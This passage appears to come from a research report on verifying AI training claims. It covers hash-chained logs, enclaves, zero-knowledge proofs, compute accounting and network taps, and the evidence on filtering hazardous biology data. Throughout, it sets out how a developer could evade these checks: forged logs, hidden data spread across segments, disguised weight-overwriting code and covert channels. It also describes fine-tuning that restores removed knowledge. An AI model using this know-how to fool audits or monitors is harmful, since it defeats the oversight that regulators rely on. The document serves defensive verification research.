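The engineers who stopped after 30 steps could defeat this log by writing the other 270 entries before sending anyone the last hash. The chain would still be intact. An auditor with the checkpoints can confirm that each logged change matches the difference between two of them, but the engineers can make up the checkpoints too, and the check doesn't establish that a change came from training on the listed data. Requiring the engineers to send the auditor a hash after every step would only force them to invent the entries while the run was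 supposedly in progress.

Li, Yu and colleagues designed the log for a developer who carries out the updates properly but might later want to hide or alter some entries. It isn't meant to catch a developer who trains offline and then makes up a consistent history. They write that ruling this out would take outside support such as trusted time-stamping, secure hardware or proof-of-learning.

### Signed statements about a model file

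A developer can digitally sign a file with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed it and whether it has changed since. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes that developers sign claims about how they trained a model, together with a hash of the finished model file. The claims cover the datasets, training code, software environment, settings, seeds, type of processor, and start and end times. Before using the model, a company runs it through a program that checks the signature and the hash, then admits, quarantines or blocks the model. This position paper reports no experiments.

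Signatures mainly help show that the model in use is the one that was certified. A customer who downloads the weights can check that the claims were made about that exact file. The developer also can't easily deny having made a claim, which would matter to a regulator that can punish false ones. But a signature doesn't show that a claim is true. Tan and colleagues add that checks of a file's integrity cannot rule out problems in the model's behaviour, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a rare trigger switches on).

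### Secure hardware

With secure hardware, the signature comes from a chip instead of the developer. Some processors can run a program in an isolated area, known as a trusted execution environment or enclave, that the rest of the computer can't tamper with. When the program starts, the processor hashes it and signs the hash with a key that the manufacturer built in. The auditor checks this signature against the manufacturer's public records and compares the hash with the hash of a program the auditor has read. If the hashes match, the auditor knows that this program ran, even though the developer owns the computer.

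How much a chip's signature shows depends on what the program running in the enclave does. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) used an enclave to run the software that selects training examples and prepares the training records. The chip's signature could confirm that this software was used, along with settings such as those of the optimiser. The enclave added 3 to 6 per cent to the running time. The gradients stayed outside it, so the signature did not show that the updates were correct. Akgül and colleagues argue that secure hardware alone cannot establish which data a developer used or whether the updates followed the declared rules.

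An enclave that ran the whole training program would establish more. If the program hashed every mini-batch it read and the final weights, the chip's signature would tie the data to the final model. Secure hardware could also help with Liu and Sharma's recording program, whose main weakness is that it runs on the developer's own computer.

All of this depends on the key in the chip. The manufacturer, or anyone who extracts a key, could sign for a program that never ran. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang pointed out that only a handful of companies make these chips, which they see as a liability for international agreements, where trust cannot depend on one company's supply chain. They also estimate that chips designed for verification are six to ten years away. A regulator auditing a developer in its own country,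 however, might find a well-known chip maker trustworthy enough.

### How a zero-knowledge proof covers one training step

A zero-knowledge proof convinces a verifier that a computation on hidden inputs gives a certain result, without revealing anything else about those inputs or requiring trust in a chip maker. According to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an honest prover must always be able to produce a proof that the verifier accepts, and a dishonest one must have only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Checking the proof must also take much less work than repeating the computation.

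The prover's software first breaks the computation into additions and multiplications. In the toy model from an earlier section, the weight starts at 0, the mini-batch is {2, 4} and the learning rate is 0.1. The software adds 2 and 4 and halves the sum to get 3. It then subtracts 3 from the weight to get a gradient of −3, multiplies the gradient by 0.1 and subtracts the result from the weight to get 0.3. Each operation gives an equation that its inputs and output must satisfy. A real training step has millions of these equations.

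In outline, the software then turns all the equations into a claim that two polynomials are equal, and the verifier compares the polynomials at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at d points at most. Akgül and colleagues use a number system with about 2²⁵⁵ possible points, so even for polynomials of degree 1 billion, a false claim has less than a 1 in 2²²⁵ chance of passing.

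These number systems contain only whole numbers, so the software must convert the weights. With 14 binary places, it multiplies 0.3 by 16,384 and rounds to 4,915, which stands for roughly 0.29999. It handles functions such as exponentials with lookup tables. The proof therefore covers a slightly different computation from the one a GPU normally performs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this acceptable for checking a model's answers, but not for proving which operations a GPU carried out in training. Akgül and colleagues build the approximations into the training rules, with stated limits on the error. Their models were 2 to 3 per cent worse on perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word.

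### Joining the proofs into one

A proof of training has to connect the developer's data and starting weights to the finished model. Akgül and colleagues do this in five stages.

1. The developer publishes a hash of the starting weights, a hash of the training rules and a commitment to the dataset. For the dataset, it hashes every example, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and continues until only one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
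2. The software selects the examples for each step. It can use a public seed, so that the auditor can recalculate the selection, or keep the selection secret and prove that the examples belong to the dataset. In a dataset of about 270 million passages, such as the invented developer's, it takes at most 29 hashes to connect a passage to the root.
3. For each step, the developer proves that the new weights follow from the old weights, the selected examples and the declared settings. The proof includes a hash of the weights before the step and another of the weights after it.
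4. The developer joins neighbouring proofs in pairs by proving that both are valid and that the second starts from the weights where the first ended. Nine rounds of this turn 300 proofs into one.
5. The auditor checks the final proof against the hashes from the first stage.

Each proof has to start where the previous one ended, so the developer can't add undocumented training on virology papers between two steps. A valid proof therefore shows that the record is accurate and complete from the starting weights onwards. As with replay, the earlier history of those weights needs separate evidence. When Akgül and colleagues deliberately changed the learning rate or another setting without declaring it, the proof failed immediately.

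The time needed to prove a training step depends on how many weights the developer trains. With LoRA, this depends on the size of the added matrices, called the rank. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, but LoRA at rank 8 trains only 65,536 numbers for it. On a server with two to four large GPUs, proving a step took 16.8 seconds at rank 8 and 31.2 seconds at rank 16 for sequences of 2,048 tokens. With sequences twice as long, the time at rank 8 rose to 40 seconds. The researchers measured these times themselves and published them in October 2025. The final proof is about 4 megabytes, and a laptop can check it in less than a fifth of a second.

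At 16.8 seconds per step, the proofs for a 300-step run would take about 84 minutes. This figure is only illustrative, because Akgül and colleagues used 64 examples per step, while the hypothetical developer used 2,048 passages. The proofs would need even more computation if the unlearning run changed all 7 billion weights. Akgül and colleagues say that LoRA makes the proof about ten times smaller than in systems that prove updates to all the weights.

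LoRA also has a drawback for removing hazardous knowledge, because it leaves the original weights unchanged. If the developer publishes the added matrices as a separate file, anyone can leave them out and get the original model back.

### Proving a pretraining run

In pretraining, every step changes all the weights. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier proof system, Kaizen, that needs about 15 minutes to prove one training step of VGG-11, an image classifier far smaller than the invented developer's model. Even at that speed, proving 131,130 steps one after another would take 3.7 years. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate that proving the training of a large model would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. Proving a five-day run would then take nearly 7,000 years on the same processors.

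One proposal is to prove only a sample of the work. Before training, the developer publishes a hash that covers the model's design, the dataset and the starting weights. During training, the developer's GPUs hash six intermediate results in every layer at every step, and the software links these hashes into a chain. The auditor closes the chain by signing the last hash and only then reveals the random seed that determines which steps to check.

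For each of these steps, the developer repeats the calculation on its own GPUs and feeds the intermediate results into a proof program. The program proves that these results match the published hashes, then picks random entries from them and proves that they follow from the inputs. For a matrix multiplication, checking one entry takes only one row of the first matrix and one column of the second. The program would use the same 16-bit and 32-bit arithmetic as the GPUs, so the developer would not have to train with approximations.

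Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a training run the size of Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion weights. That is $2 million to $10 million on a budget of $100 million. Nobody has measured the extra cost on a run of that size. Most of the estimate is for deterministic training, which they say is 1.6 to 8.2 per cent slower on a 7-billion-weight model with eight GPUs. The estimate leaves out the cost of producing the proofs. The design also relies on monitoring the traffic between the developer's machines, because otherwise all the evidence would come from the developer.

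As in replay, sampling can easily miss changes confined to a few steps. The developer must also be able to recover the weights at any step the auditor picks. Saving the invented developer's weights at every step would take 1.8 petabytes, so the proposal is to keep only the weights from the last 100 steps (1.4 terabytes here) and recreate older ones from checkpoints when the auditor asks for them.

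Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a working prototype to take about three years, and they list 13 open problems. Their design does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. That excludes much current practice, and they acknowledge that both are increasingly important for the most capable models. The design would cover the hypothetical developer's pretraining if the model uses all its weights for every token.

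### Masking removed data inside a proof

A developer that retrains a model without certain documents has to show that it left them out and changed nothing else. It could commit to a second, smaller dataset, but would then have to prove that the two datasets differ only in those documents. *zkUnlearner* keeps the original dataset and adds a list of bits, one per example, with 1 for keep and 0 for remove. The proof multiplies each example's contribution by its bit. If example i has gradient gᵢ and bit bᵢ, the average gradient becomes

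(b₁g₁ + b₂g₂ + … + b_N g_N) / (b₁ + b₂ + … + b_N)

In the toy model, the dataset is 2, 4 and 9, and somebody wants the 4 removed. Setting the bits to 1, 0, 1 excludes the 4, so the average gradient is ((w − 2) + (w − 9)) / 2, or w − 5.5. The developer would get the same gradient from a dataset that never contained the 4.

The commitment to the original dataset stays valid, so the developer cannot add new documents while removing old ones. The developer also publishes a commitment to the bits, which hides from outsiders which documents were removed and how many. When a second removal request arrives, the proof combines the new list with the previous one so that every 0 stays 0. The method can also mask part of an example, such as the pixels that show a face.

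In this scheme, the data's owner checks and signs the commitment to her own bits. A hospital could do this for its case report. Hazardous virology has no single owner, so an auditor would have to see the bits or get proof that the developer used the declared filter to set them.

A proof of retraining does not by itself prevent data forging, since the developer might choose mini-batches whose updates imitate those from the removed documents. *zkUnlearner* therefore selects the mini-batches with a verifiable random function. This function takes an input and the developer's secret key, and produces a random-looking number and a proof that the number is correct. This prevents the developer from trying different mini-batches until one gives the update it wants.

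Random selection doesn't help if the dataset contains a near-copy of a removed document, because the copy produces almost the same update whenever it is selected. The developer must therefore also prove how much the update from each example in a selected mini-batch differs from the removed document's update. An example counts as suspicious if the difference is below a threshold. In a dispute over consent, a suspicious example might belong to someone who has agreed to its use, so somebody has to decide what to do with it. In an audit of hazardous knowledge, the near-copy should normally be removed too.

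All this requires retraining from scratch with a proof of every step, which at present takes far too much computation for a large language model. In *ZK-APEX*, Maheri, Cotterill and colleagues (2025) call proofs of full retraining impractical and instead prove that a quicker, approximate method was carried out. They consider a company that wants data removed from models that its customers have adapted on their own devices. The company publishes a list of the weights most closely connected with the data. Each device sets those weights to zero and adjusts others with a fixed formula to limit the damage. The method uses no random mini-batches, so the customer cannot cheat by forging them. Producing the proof took about two hours for an image classifier.

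### Committing to the model before the test

Zero-knowledge proofs can also cover a test of the finished model. In *zkLLMPoT*, which Liang and colleagues published in October 2026, the developer commits to the finished weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights predict it. Liang and colleagues call this a "proof of training", but the proof contains no gradients or weight updates, and the developer could have produced the weights in any way. By the definitions used here, it therefore supports an outcome certificate.

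A proof that leaves out the training requires much less computation. Its main operations, which the researchers measured separately, took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These times don't cover a complete proof. An auditor with access to the weights could run the same test much faster, so the method is mainly useful when the developer won't share them. It assures the auditor that the result came from the committed weights, not from a special version prepared for the audit. But a recovery test would need a further proof, because it involves training.

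Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues showed in *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (July 2026) that a developer who knows the audit data in advance can obtain a valid certificate for a model that behaves very differently on new data. They conclude that the developer must finalize both the model and its training data before seeing the audit data, and that the audit data must be fresh and independent of both.

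This is a problem for the invented developer's certificate, because its 868 biology questions have been public since 2024. The auditor needs new questions and can't safely reuse them once the developer has seen them. At the average cost of the WMDP questions, about $48 each, 868 new ones might cost around $42,000 per audit, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model.

An audit that uses both a training record and a test would go in this order:

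1. Before training, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and the settings.
2. During training, it publishes a hash after every step.
3. After the last step, it commits to the finished weights.
4. The auditor then draws the random numbers that determine which steps to check, and reveals the test questions.

If the auditor reveals too early which steps it will check, the developer can run those steps honestly and cheat on the others. The developer can also choose a dataset that suits the finished model if it commits to the data too late.

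### Whether the method works

Even a complete proof of training covers only the rules written into it. For example, Akgül and colleagues' method lets the developer prove that it used no more than a set number of examples from each category. An auditor could ask for a limit of zero on hazardous virology. But the proof counts examples by the labels the developer gave them, so it would still be valid if the developer had labelled a hazardous virology paper as general biology.

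If the developer instead proves that it ran the declared filter on every document and trained only on those that passed, the auditor can be sure that the model was not trained on any document with two or more of the listed terms. But a paper that describes a hazardous method in different words could still have passed, and the model might work out part of the method from ordinary biology.

The same applies to unlearning. Maheri and colleagues define success as behaving like a model retrained without the removed data, but they use the retrained model only in their own experiments. The proof shows only that the device applied the formula, which may not have removed anything. Likewise, the invented developer could prove all 300 of its unlearning steps, and the proof would remain valid even if a few steps of fine-tuning brought the answers back. Showing that a filter or an unlearning method works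 requires testing the resulting models.

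## How can an auditor find training that the record leaves out?

Replays, memorisation tests and zero-knowledge proofs all start from a list of steps that the developer provides. An auditor can pick a step from the list and check whether it took place, but can't pick one that the developer left out. Checking individual steps therefore can't show whether the list is complete.

In principle, an exact replay of every listed step, from verified random weights to the released file, would rule out unlisted training. In real audits, the auditor replays only a sample of the steps, accepts small differences, often takes the starting checkpoint on trust, and stops at the file named in the certificate. Any of these gaps can hide undeclared training.

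### What a developer might leave out

The most obvious omission is extra data in a declared training run. The data could be in new mini-batches between the documented steps or, as Choi and colleagues note, added to existing mini-batches.

The starting checkpoint can also have undisclosed earlier training. Suppose the invented developer had downloaded an open model trained on unfiltered text, then trained it further on the 550 billion filtered tokens. Its log could accurately record all of the further training and still omit the original training. Choi and colleagues list two motives for hiding earlier training, which are to avoid scrutiny of the additional data and computing and to save money by copying someone else's work. The usual checks on the starting weights should expose this, because pretrained weights no longer look random.

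An unlearning run is harder to check for unrecorded training because it is supposed to start from a trained model. A company that applies unlearning to another company's open model may not know what that model was trained on, in which case it can't say whether its forget set covers the relevant papers.

Synthetic data can also leave a gap in the record. If a language model wrote part of the training text, the log may list every word of that text but contain no information about the model that wrote it. A model trained on unfiltered data could restate a hazardous method in words that the filter doesn't catch, or pass on traits in less visible ways. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, suggest that developers show where a random sample of their data came from, which for synthetic text means producing the program that generated it. They concede that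 somebody could have tampered with the source as well. For a removal claim, the auditor would also need the training record of the model that wrote the text, and possibly of an earlier model that wrote some of that model's data.

Finally, the developer may keep training after the audit. A certificate covers only the weights that match one hash. If the developer fine-tunes the model a month later for a biotechnology customer, the hash changes and the certificate no longer applies, but customers who see only the model's answers won't notice. A few hundred steps of fine-tuning have undone earlier safeguards, so leaving this training out of the record can matter as much as any omission from pretraining.

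One remedy comes from work on arms control. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI), gives examples of rules that governments might agree on. One rule would require developers to commit every checkpoint and its training data to an independent body, during and after training. Another would let them use only approved models, even internally. A certificate of knowledge removal could likewise lapse whenever the model's hash changes. These measures don't help once a developer has published the weights, because anyone can then fine-tune them in private.

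### Extra data in one segment

The replay that revealed 5 per cent extra computer code in a GPT-2 segment was part of a larger experiment by Choi and colleagues. They altered the first, tenth or last of the run's 18 segments, each about 490 million tokens long, by adding either the code or 50 per cent more web text from the same source as the declared data. They repeated this with four random seeds.

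The memorisation test, run on 1 per cent of the declared data, did not distinguish the record from an honest one. But a plot of the distance between successive checkpoints showed a spike at the altered segment, because extra training moves the weights further. Replay then confirmed both kinds of addition.

A developer can suppress the spike in at least two ways. It can skip some declared data and train on the same amount of undeclared data instead, but this risks failing the check for skipped data. It can also add data to every segment, which raises the whole curve so that no segment stands out. Random replays defend against this second method. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their methods would miss a modest amount of data added to a few segments.

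Whether an auditor would catch the invented developer depends largely on how it spreads the data. Suppose it wants to hide 30,000 virology papers of 10,000 tokens each, or 300 million tokens. Putting them all in one segment would add 55 per cent to it, slightly more than the largest addition in the experiment, and the distance plot would probably show a spike. Spread over 20 segments, they would add 2.7 per cent to each, which is less than Choi and colleagues tried. Spread over all 1,000, they would add only 30 papers, or 0.05 per cent, to each segment, and every segment might well pass a replay that tolerates rounding errors.

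If the auditor can replay training exactly, spreading the added papers over more segments makes them easier to catch, because every altered segment fails its replay. A developer that spreads them over the whole run fails the first replay. With 20 altered segments, 100 random replays have an 88 per cent chance of catching at least one. They would probably miss a single altered segment, but the distance plot covers that case. An auditor with exact replay and all the checkpoints is therefore fairly likely to detect additions of this size, though a few dozen papers in one segment could still escape.

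### Training hidden in declared files

A developer can also hide training in the files of a formally complete record. Baker and colleagues describe a program that looks like training code but overwrites the weights with values stored in the "data". Those values could come from training done elsewhere, on any data. Replay wouldn't expose this, because the auditor would run the same program and get the same weights.

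To prevent this, they propose that the auditor accept only code with the structure of ordinary training:

Wᵢ₊₁ = Wᵢ + u(g₁, …, gᵢ), where gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on mini-batch Xᵢ at weights Wᵢ

The function u turns the gradients calculated so far into an update. Its code has to be too short to hold billions of weights, for example under 10,000 characters. The auditor runs each part of the program in isolation and calculates the gradients with separate code known to be correct. A developer could then insert already trained weights only through the part that calculates the loss, so the auditor can concentrate on inspecting that part.

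The declared text needs inspection too, because a developer could disguise hazardous material in it, such as biological sequences. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing each token's frequency in the text with its usual frequency, measuring how well an ordinary language model predicts the text, or having a capable model read it. They offer these as supplementary checks and report no experiments on how well they work. They also warn that formally proving what a program does can severely restrict how engineers write it.

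### Compute accounting

An auditor can also look for undeclared training outside the developer's files, by checking how its processors were used. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes this as compute accounting. A data centre keeps a register of its work, a verifier checks the entries, and the data centre then shows that too few processor-hours are unaccounted for to allow a violation.

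A common rule of thumb gives the computing that a training run needs:

training compute = 6 × weights × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per weight for each token. Predicting the next token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and calculating the gradients takes about four. The invented developer's pretraining therefore took 6 × 7 billion × 550 billion, or about 2.3 × 10²² operations. The table compares this with several amounts of training that the developer might leave out of the record.

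| Undeclared training | Tokens | Operations | Processor-hours | Share of declared run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% extra data in one segment | 27.5 million | 1.2 × 10¹⁸ | 0.8 | 0.005% |
| 30,000 virology papers | 300 million | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ | 8 | 0.05% |
| 300 steps of fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 5.3 × 10¹⁹ | 35 | 0.2% |
| Everything within a 1% error | 5.5 billion | 2.3 × 10²⁰ | 154 | 1% |
| A second pretraining run | 550 billion | 2.3 × 10²² | 15,400 | 100% |

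Accounts accurate to 1 per cent would not reveal training on the 30,000 papers. The developer could train on 18 times as many and stay within that margin of error. The accounts also couldn't show whether the 300 unlearning steps had taken place.

An accuracy of 1 per cent is also optimistic. One method that Baker and colleagues describe estimates how many processor-hours the declared work should have taken:

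hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a processor's theoretical speed that the training achieves. If the hypothetical developer's processors have a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second, its run reached about 42 per cent. If its engineers could reach 45 per cent, an auditor who assumed 42 per cent would overlook about 1,100 spare processor-hours, enough to train on over 40 billion undeclared tokens. The auditor could close this gap by assuming a higher utilisation, but honest developers who train less efficiently would then have hours they couldn't explain.

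Measuring electricity instead is also imprecise, because the energy an operation uses depends on factors such as the type of work and the temperature. Baker and colleagues mention that Meta's training speed for Llama 3 varied by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day. A developer could also overstate the work it did, for example by declaring the same work twice.

Compute accounting is better suited to large omissions. If the developer had secretly pretrained an unfiltered model on the same processors and used it as the starting checkpoint, the accounts would show about twice the declared computing. Generating synthetic data also takes a lot of computing. A model with 70 billion weights needs about 2 × 70 billion operations per token, so generating a tenth of the training text would take a third as much computing as the declared run. But the developer could buy that text from another company,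 and the computing would then be recorded in that company's accounts.

No auditor can yet buy such a system. In 2025 Baker and colleagues wrote that engineers still had to develop sensors, tamper-proof enclosures and better models of processor efficiency, among other things. Their proposals were aimed at projects that use thousands of high-end chips for several months. Two thousand chips running for two months would provide nearly 200 times the processor-hours of the invented developer's whole pretraining run. They noted that a rule covering 90 per cent of a large model's training data would be within their scope, but that a rule covering all of it might not be, because a small amount of computing could be enough to break the stricter rule. Knowledge removal usually needs a rule that covers all the training data.

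### Network taps

Cankaya also expects total computing figures to be inadequate and proposes recording what enters and leaves the servers. A network tap is a device that copies traffic from a cable without interrupting it. The proposed system would work in four stages:

1. The tap hashes all the traffic that crosses the boundary of a group of servers. Only the hashes leave the building.
2. The developer stores the traffic and writes a manifest that describes what each stretch of it contained.
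3. The auditor later picks hashes at random, and the developer has to supply the matching traffic to a sealed set of computers in its own data centre.
4. These computers, which come from separate suppliers, compare the traffic with the manifest, recompute the work and release only a short verdict that all of them agree on.

This gives the auditor what a training log can't, which is a list that includes the undeclared work. The tap hashes everything that passes, whether or not the developer has declared it. A developer with something to hide has to give that traffic a false label and hope that the auditor doesn't pick it. If a fraction p of the traffic is mislabelled and each check exposes a false label, the chance of catching at least one in n checks is

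1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The virology papers would make up about 0.05 per cent of the training text entering the cluster. With 3,000 random checks of that text, the auditor would have about an 80 per cent chance of finding some of the papers, and with 5,500 checks about 95 per cent. The number of checks needed depends on the papers' share of the text, not on the size of the run, so taps are one of the few outside methods that could reveal an omission this small.

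Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a model. When a model answers customers, a few hundred processors can work as a closed group, and the traffic across the group's boundary is mostly text. During training, the processors constantly exchange gradients and save checkpoints, which takes far more bandwidth. The auditor must either draw the boundary around the whole cluster or tap these faster links, probably by sampling their traffic at random. A boundary around all 128 of the invented developer's processors seems manageable, but for the largest developers it would have to enclose an entire data centre or more.

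A developer might also send data past the tap, for instance by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks that keeping such hidden channels below kilobits per second is much more achievable than blocking them entirely. At 1 kilobit per second, sending in the 30,000 papers would take about 56 days, assuming two bytes per token, though a few hundred could get in within a day. Sending out 14 gigabytes of altered weights would take three and a half years.

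The system exists only as a draft design. Stock exchanges and security companies already use taps that record traffic, but Cankaya reports that nobody has built the hard-wired device the design needs to strip hidden signals from that traffic. An optional check times how quickly a server can produce the contents of its memory, to show that it holds nothing else. This check has not been shown to work at the required precision.

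Chips that log their own workloads could in principle also reveal small runs. Baker and colleagues say a limited version already exists, but they doubt that the security features of current chips would withstand a determined owner.

### Chips, buildings and staff

A tap is useful only on servers that the auditor knows about. Training on the 30,000 papers takes about eight processor-hours, or roughly an hour on a rented server with eight processors. At the $2 per processor-hour that Baker and colleagues use in one of their calculations, this would cost about $17, too little for a financial audit to detect.

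Governments could track the chips. Scher and Thiergart propose that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. They say this could begin immediately if countries allowed access, whereas most of the other mechanisms they studied need years of research. Inspectors have long done similar work at nuclear sites. Baker and colleagues would add random checks on chips from manufacture to destruction, and satellite images of suspected data centres. These measures could reveal hidden facilities with thousands of chips, but would not reveal a single rented server. Baker and colleagues also suggest that owners of small numbers of chips might be exempt.

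Scher and Thiergart also consider limiting the bandwidth between groups of chips, so that the groups can run a model to answer questions but can't train one together. Their example is a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another and slow links to the outside. This might prevent a very large training run. But the invented developer used exactly 128 processors for its entire pretraining, so the limit would not prevent a run of that size or a shorter one.

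The amount of computing matters less when an auditor asks employees. An engineer who added the virology papers knows about them whether the training took eight processor-hours or 8,000. Baker and colleagues propose that employees regularly visit an office that the verifier controls, where they could read the parts of the developer's declarations about their own work and report anything false. If everyone's visit lasts equally long, the employer can't tell who spoke up. Rewards could encourage people to come forward, provided the verifier pays only for allegations it can confirm independently.

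Other industries already use whistleblower programmes and interviews, which need no new technology. How well they would work depends on how many people know about the unrecorded training. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for its Gemini models. But one person can add a few files to a training run, and Baker and colleagues doubt that these methods would be reliable for small-scale violations. They also expect AI to take over more of the engineering, which would leave fewer people to ask.

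Interviews are probably most useful for finding training that a team left out of the record by accident. A team may have restarted its run from an old backup, or briefly fine-tuned the model to fix a bug, and forgotten to log it. It has no reason to lie about this, so asking each engineer what happened between the last two checkpoints could reveal more than a sensor would.

### Deterrence and honest mistakes

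An auditor who can't detect every omission might still deter most of them. Cryptographers call someone who cheats only when discovery is very unlikely a "covert adversary". Cankaya writes the condition for deterring one as, in effect,

chance of detection × cost of getting caught > expected gain

Suppose the invented developer finds that its filter failed and considers hiding this. Repeating the pretraining would cost about $31,000 at $2 per processor-hour. If the auditor has a 10 per cent chance of discovering the deception, a penalty above $310,000 would make hiding the failure more expensive on average than retraining, provided the developer gains nothing else from the deception. A developer that expects the unfiltered model to win valuable customers has more to gain, so deterring it would take a larger penalty or a higher chance of detection.

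Several weak checks can add up, because a covert adversary has to evade all of them every time. A 10 per cent chance of detection per model becomes 65 per cent over ten models if the chances are independent. Stored records raise the chance further, because an auditor can re-examine them years later with better software. However, Cankaya points out that an adversary can practise on a private copy of the monitoring system and act only when a method works reliably. The chances of detection would then not be independent, and repeating the deception might not increase the risk of being caught.

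Deterrence also requires the auditor to tell deceit from error. A hash may fail to match because the developer lied, because radiation flipped a bit in memory or because the auditor's software has a fault. Suppose 1 in 100 developers cheats, the audit catches half of the cheaters, and 1 in 100 honest developers produces a mismatch that nobody can explain. About two-thirds of the developers with mismatches would then be honest, so a penalty large enough to deter cheating would fall mostly on honest developers. If the auditor instead excuses every mismatch as a fault, cheaters can also blame a fault, and the audit no longer deters them.

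Some mismatches are easy to resolve. Choi and colleagues suggest replaying a suspicious segment several more times to check whether the recorded weights are clearly out of line with the results. For the rest, Baker and colleagues propose increasingly serious responses, starting with a request for clarification, then a focused investigation, closer monitoring, a temporary pause or a partial penalty. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system in advance to learn which false alarms are typical, and to agree on an investigation procedure that ends in a finding of error or malice. The working paper does not specify the details of that procedure.

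Penalties don't deter a developer that doesn't know its record is incomplete, for example because an engineer forgot to log a restart. But a certificate of completeness, unlike a fine, doesn't require the auditor to establish a motive. If 40 training steps between two checkpoints remain unexplained, the auditor can refuse to certify the record, whether the omission was deliberate or accidental.

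## If the training data was filtered as documented, is the knowledge absent?

Suppose the auditor correctly concludes that the invented developer's record is accurate and complete, and that its filter ran on every document as described. The auditor then knows which text the model learned from, but whether the model lacks the hazardous knowledge still depends on how well the filter works. *Deep Ignorance* offers some of the best evidence on this, because O'Brien and colleagues trained the same model with and without a filter.

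### How the *Deep Ignorance* filter works

The filter's term list came from 15,231 papers in the collection behind the WMDP biology questions. A language model extracted the terms and then rechecked each one for relevance to biological risk. The researchers kept a term only if at least 40 per cent of its occurrences were in these papers rather than in papers on general biology. This left 6,178 terms.

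Next, software searched for these terms in about 410 million documents of main training text and 89 million documents for annealing, a final stretch of training on better text with a larger share of science. The strong filter, which deletes every document with two or more matches, removed 8.42 per cent of the main training documents and 9.36 per cent of the annealing documents.

The weak filter treated the main text in the same way but gave the flagged annealing documents a second check. A classifier, ModernBERT, scored each one from 0 to 1. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 labelled documents, including papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles. The classifier reads long documents in chunks, and the filter deletes a document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The filter removed 4.96 per cent of the annealing documents with a threshold of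 0.0105, but another version with a threshold of 0.5 removed only 2.02 per cent. Two developers could therefore use the same term list and classifier, and one could delete more than twice as many annealing documents as the other.

Filtering takes little computing power. The most demanding version needed 0.83 per cent as much as the training run and took about a day and a half on 80 processors.

### What the filtered models still knew

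O'Brien and colleagues first had to fix the WMDP biology test, because a model could score 46 per cent on the original questions by always picking the longest answer. They removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the answer options alone, which left the 868 in the invented developer's certificate. They also ran a second test, in which the model never sees the four options together. Software calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer separately, adjusts for length and picks the most probable answer. Guessing gives 25 per cent on both tests. The table shows the results for the models with 6.9 billion weights, with MMLU as a measure of general knowledge.

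| Filter on main text | Filter on annealing text | 868 multiple-choice questions | Answers scored separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Terms | Terms | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Terms | Terms and classifier | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Terms and classifier | Terms | 36.8% | 25.2% | 43.2% |

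The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the software scored the answers separately, but clearly better on the multiple-choice questions. A score of 35.4 per cent means about 307 correct answers, 90 more than guessing would give on average. If the invented developer's filter worked equally well, the filtered model would score above the 25 per cent mark until the unlearning run lowered its score further.

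The extra 90 answers could come from documents the filter missed, from ordinary biology or from shortcuts that remain in the questions. A failed experiment suggests that shortcuts play a part. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on deliberately false text about biological threats, and the filtered models' scores often rose, even though false text should not teach correct facts. The researchers suspect that the biology-themed text helped the models exploit patterns in the questions. They also tested whether the filtered models scored lower because they lacked practice with multiple-choice questions. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of a filtered and an unfiltered model by about two points each, so lack of practice is unlikely to explain the gap between them.

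### Teaching the model what the filter removed

The researchers then tried to put the knowledge in. They fine-tuned the models twice through a collection of 24,453 dual-use papers, for about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a trained model's activations on hazardous text. The unchanged scores are good evidence that the filter had kept most of the knowledge out, leaving little for harmless training to restore.

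The attack's 10,000 steps used only about as much text as 73 pretraining steps, because each step used 16 passages, against 2,048 in pretraining. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that undoing the filter would cost under $100 for someone who already has the papers. O'Brien and colleagues concede that the amount of training is small, but argue that the real obstacle would be getting good training text, since WMDP was expensive to make. That argument seems weaker for published science. The 24,453 papers came from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research, so an attacker would mainly lack the expertise to choose them.

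If this attack succeeded, it would make the developer's removal claim less useful, particularly for a model whose weights anyone can download. It would not make the claim false, because the attack supplies the removed papers.

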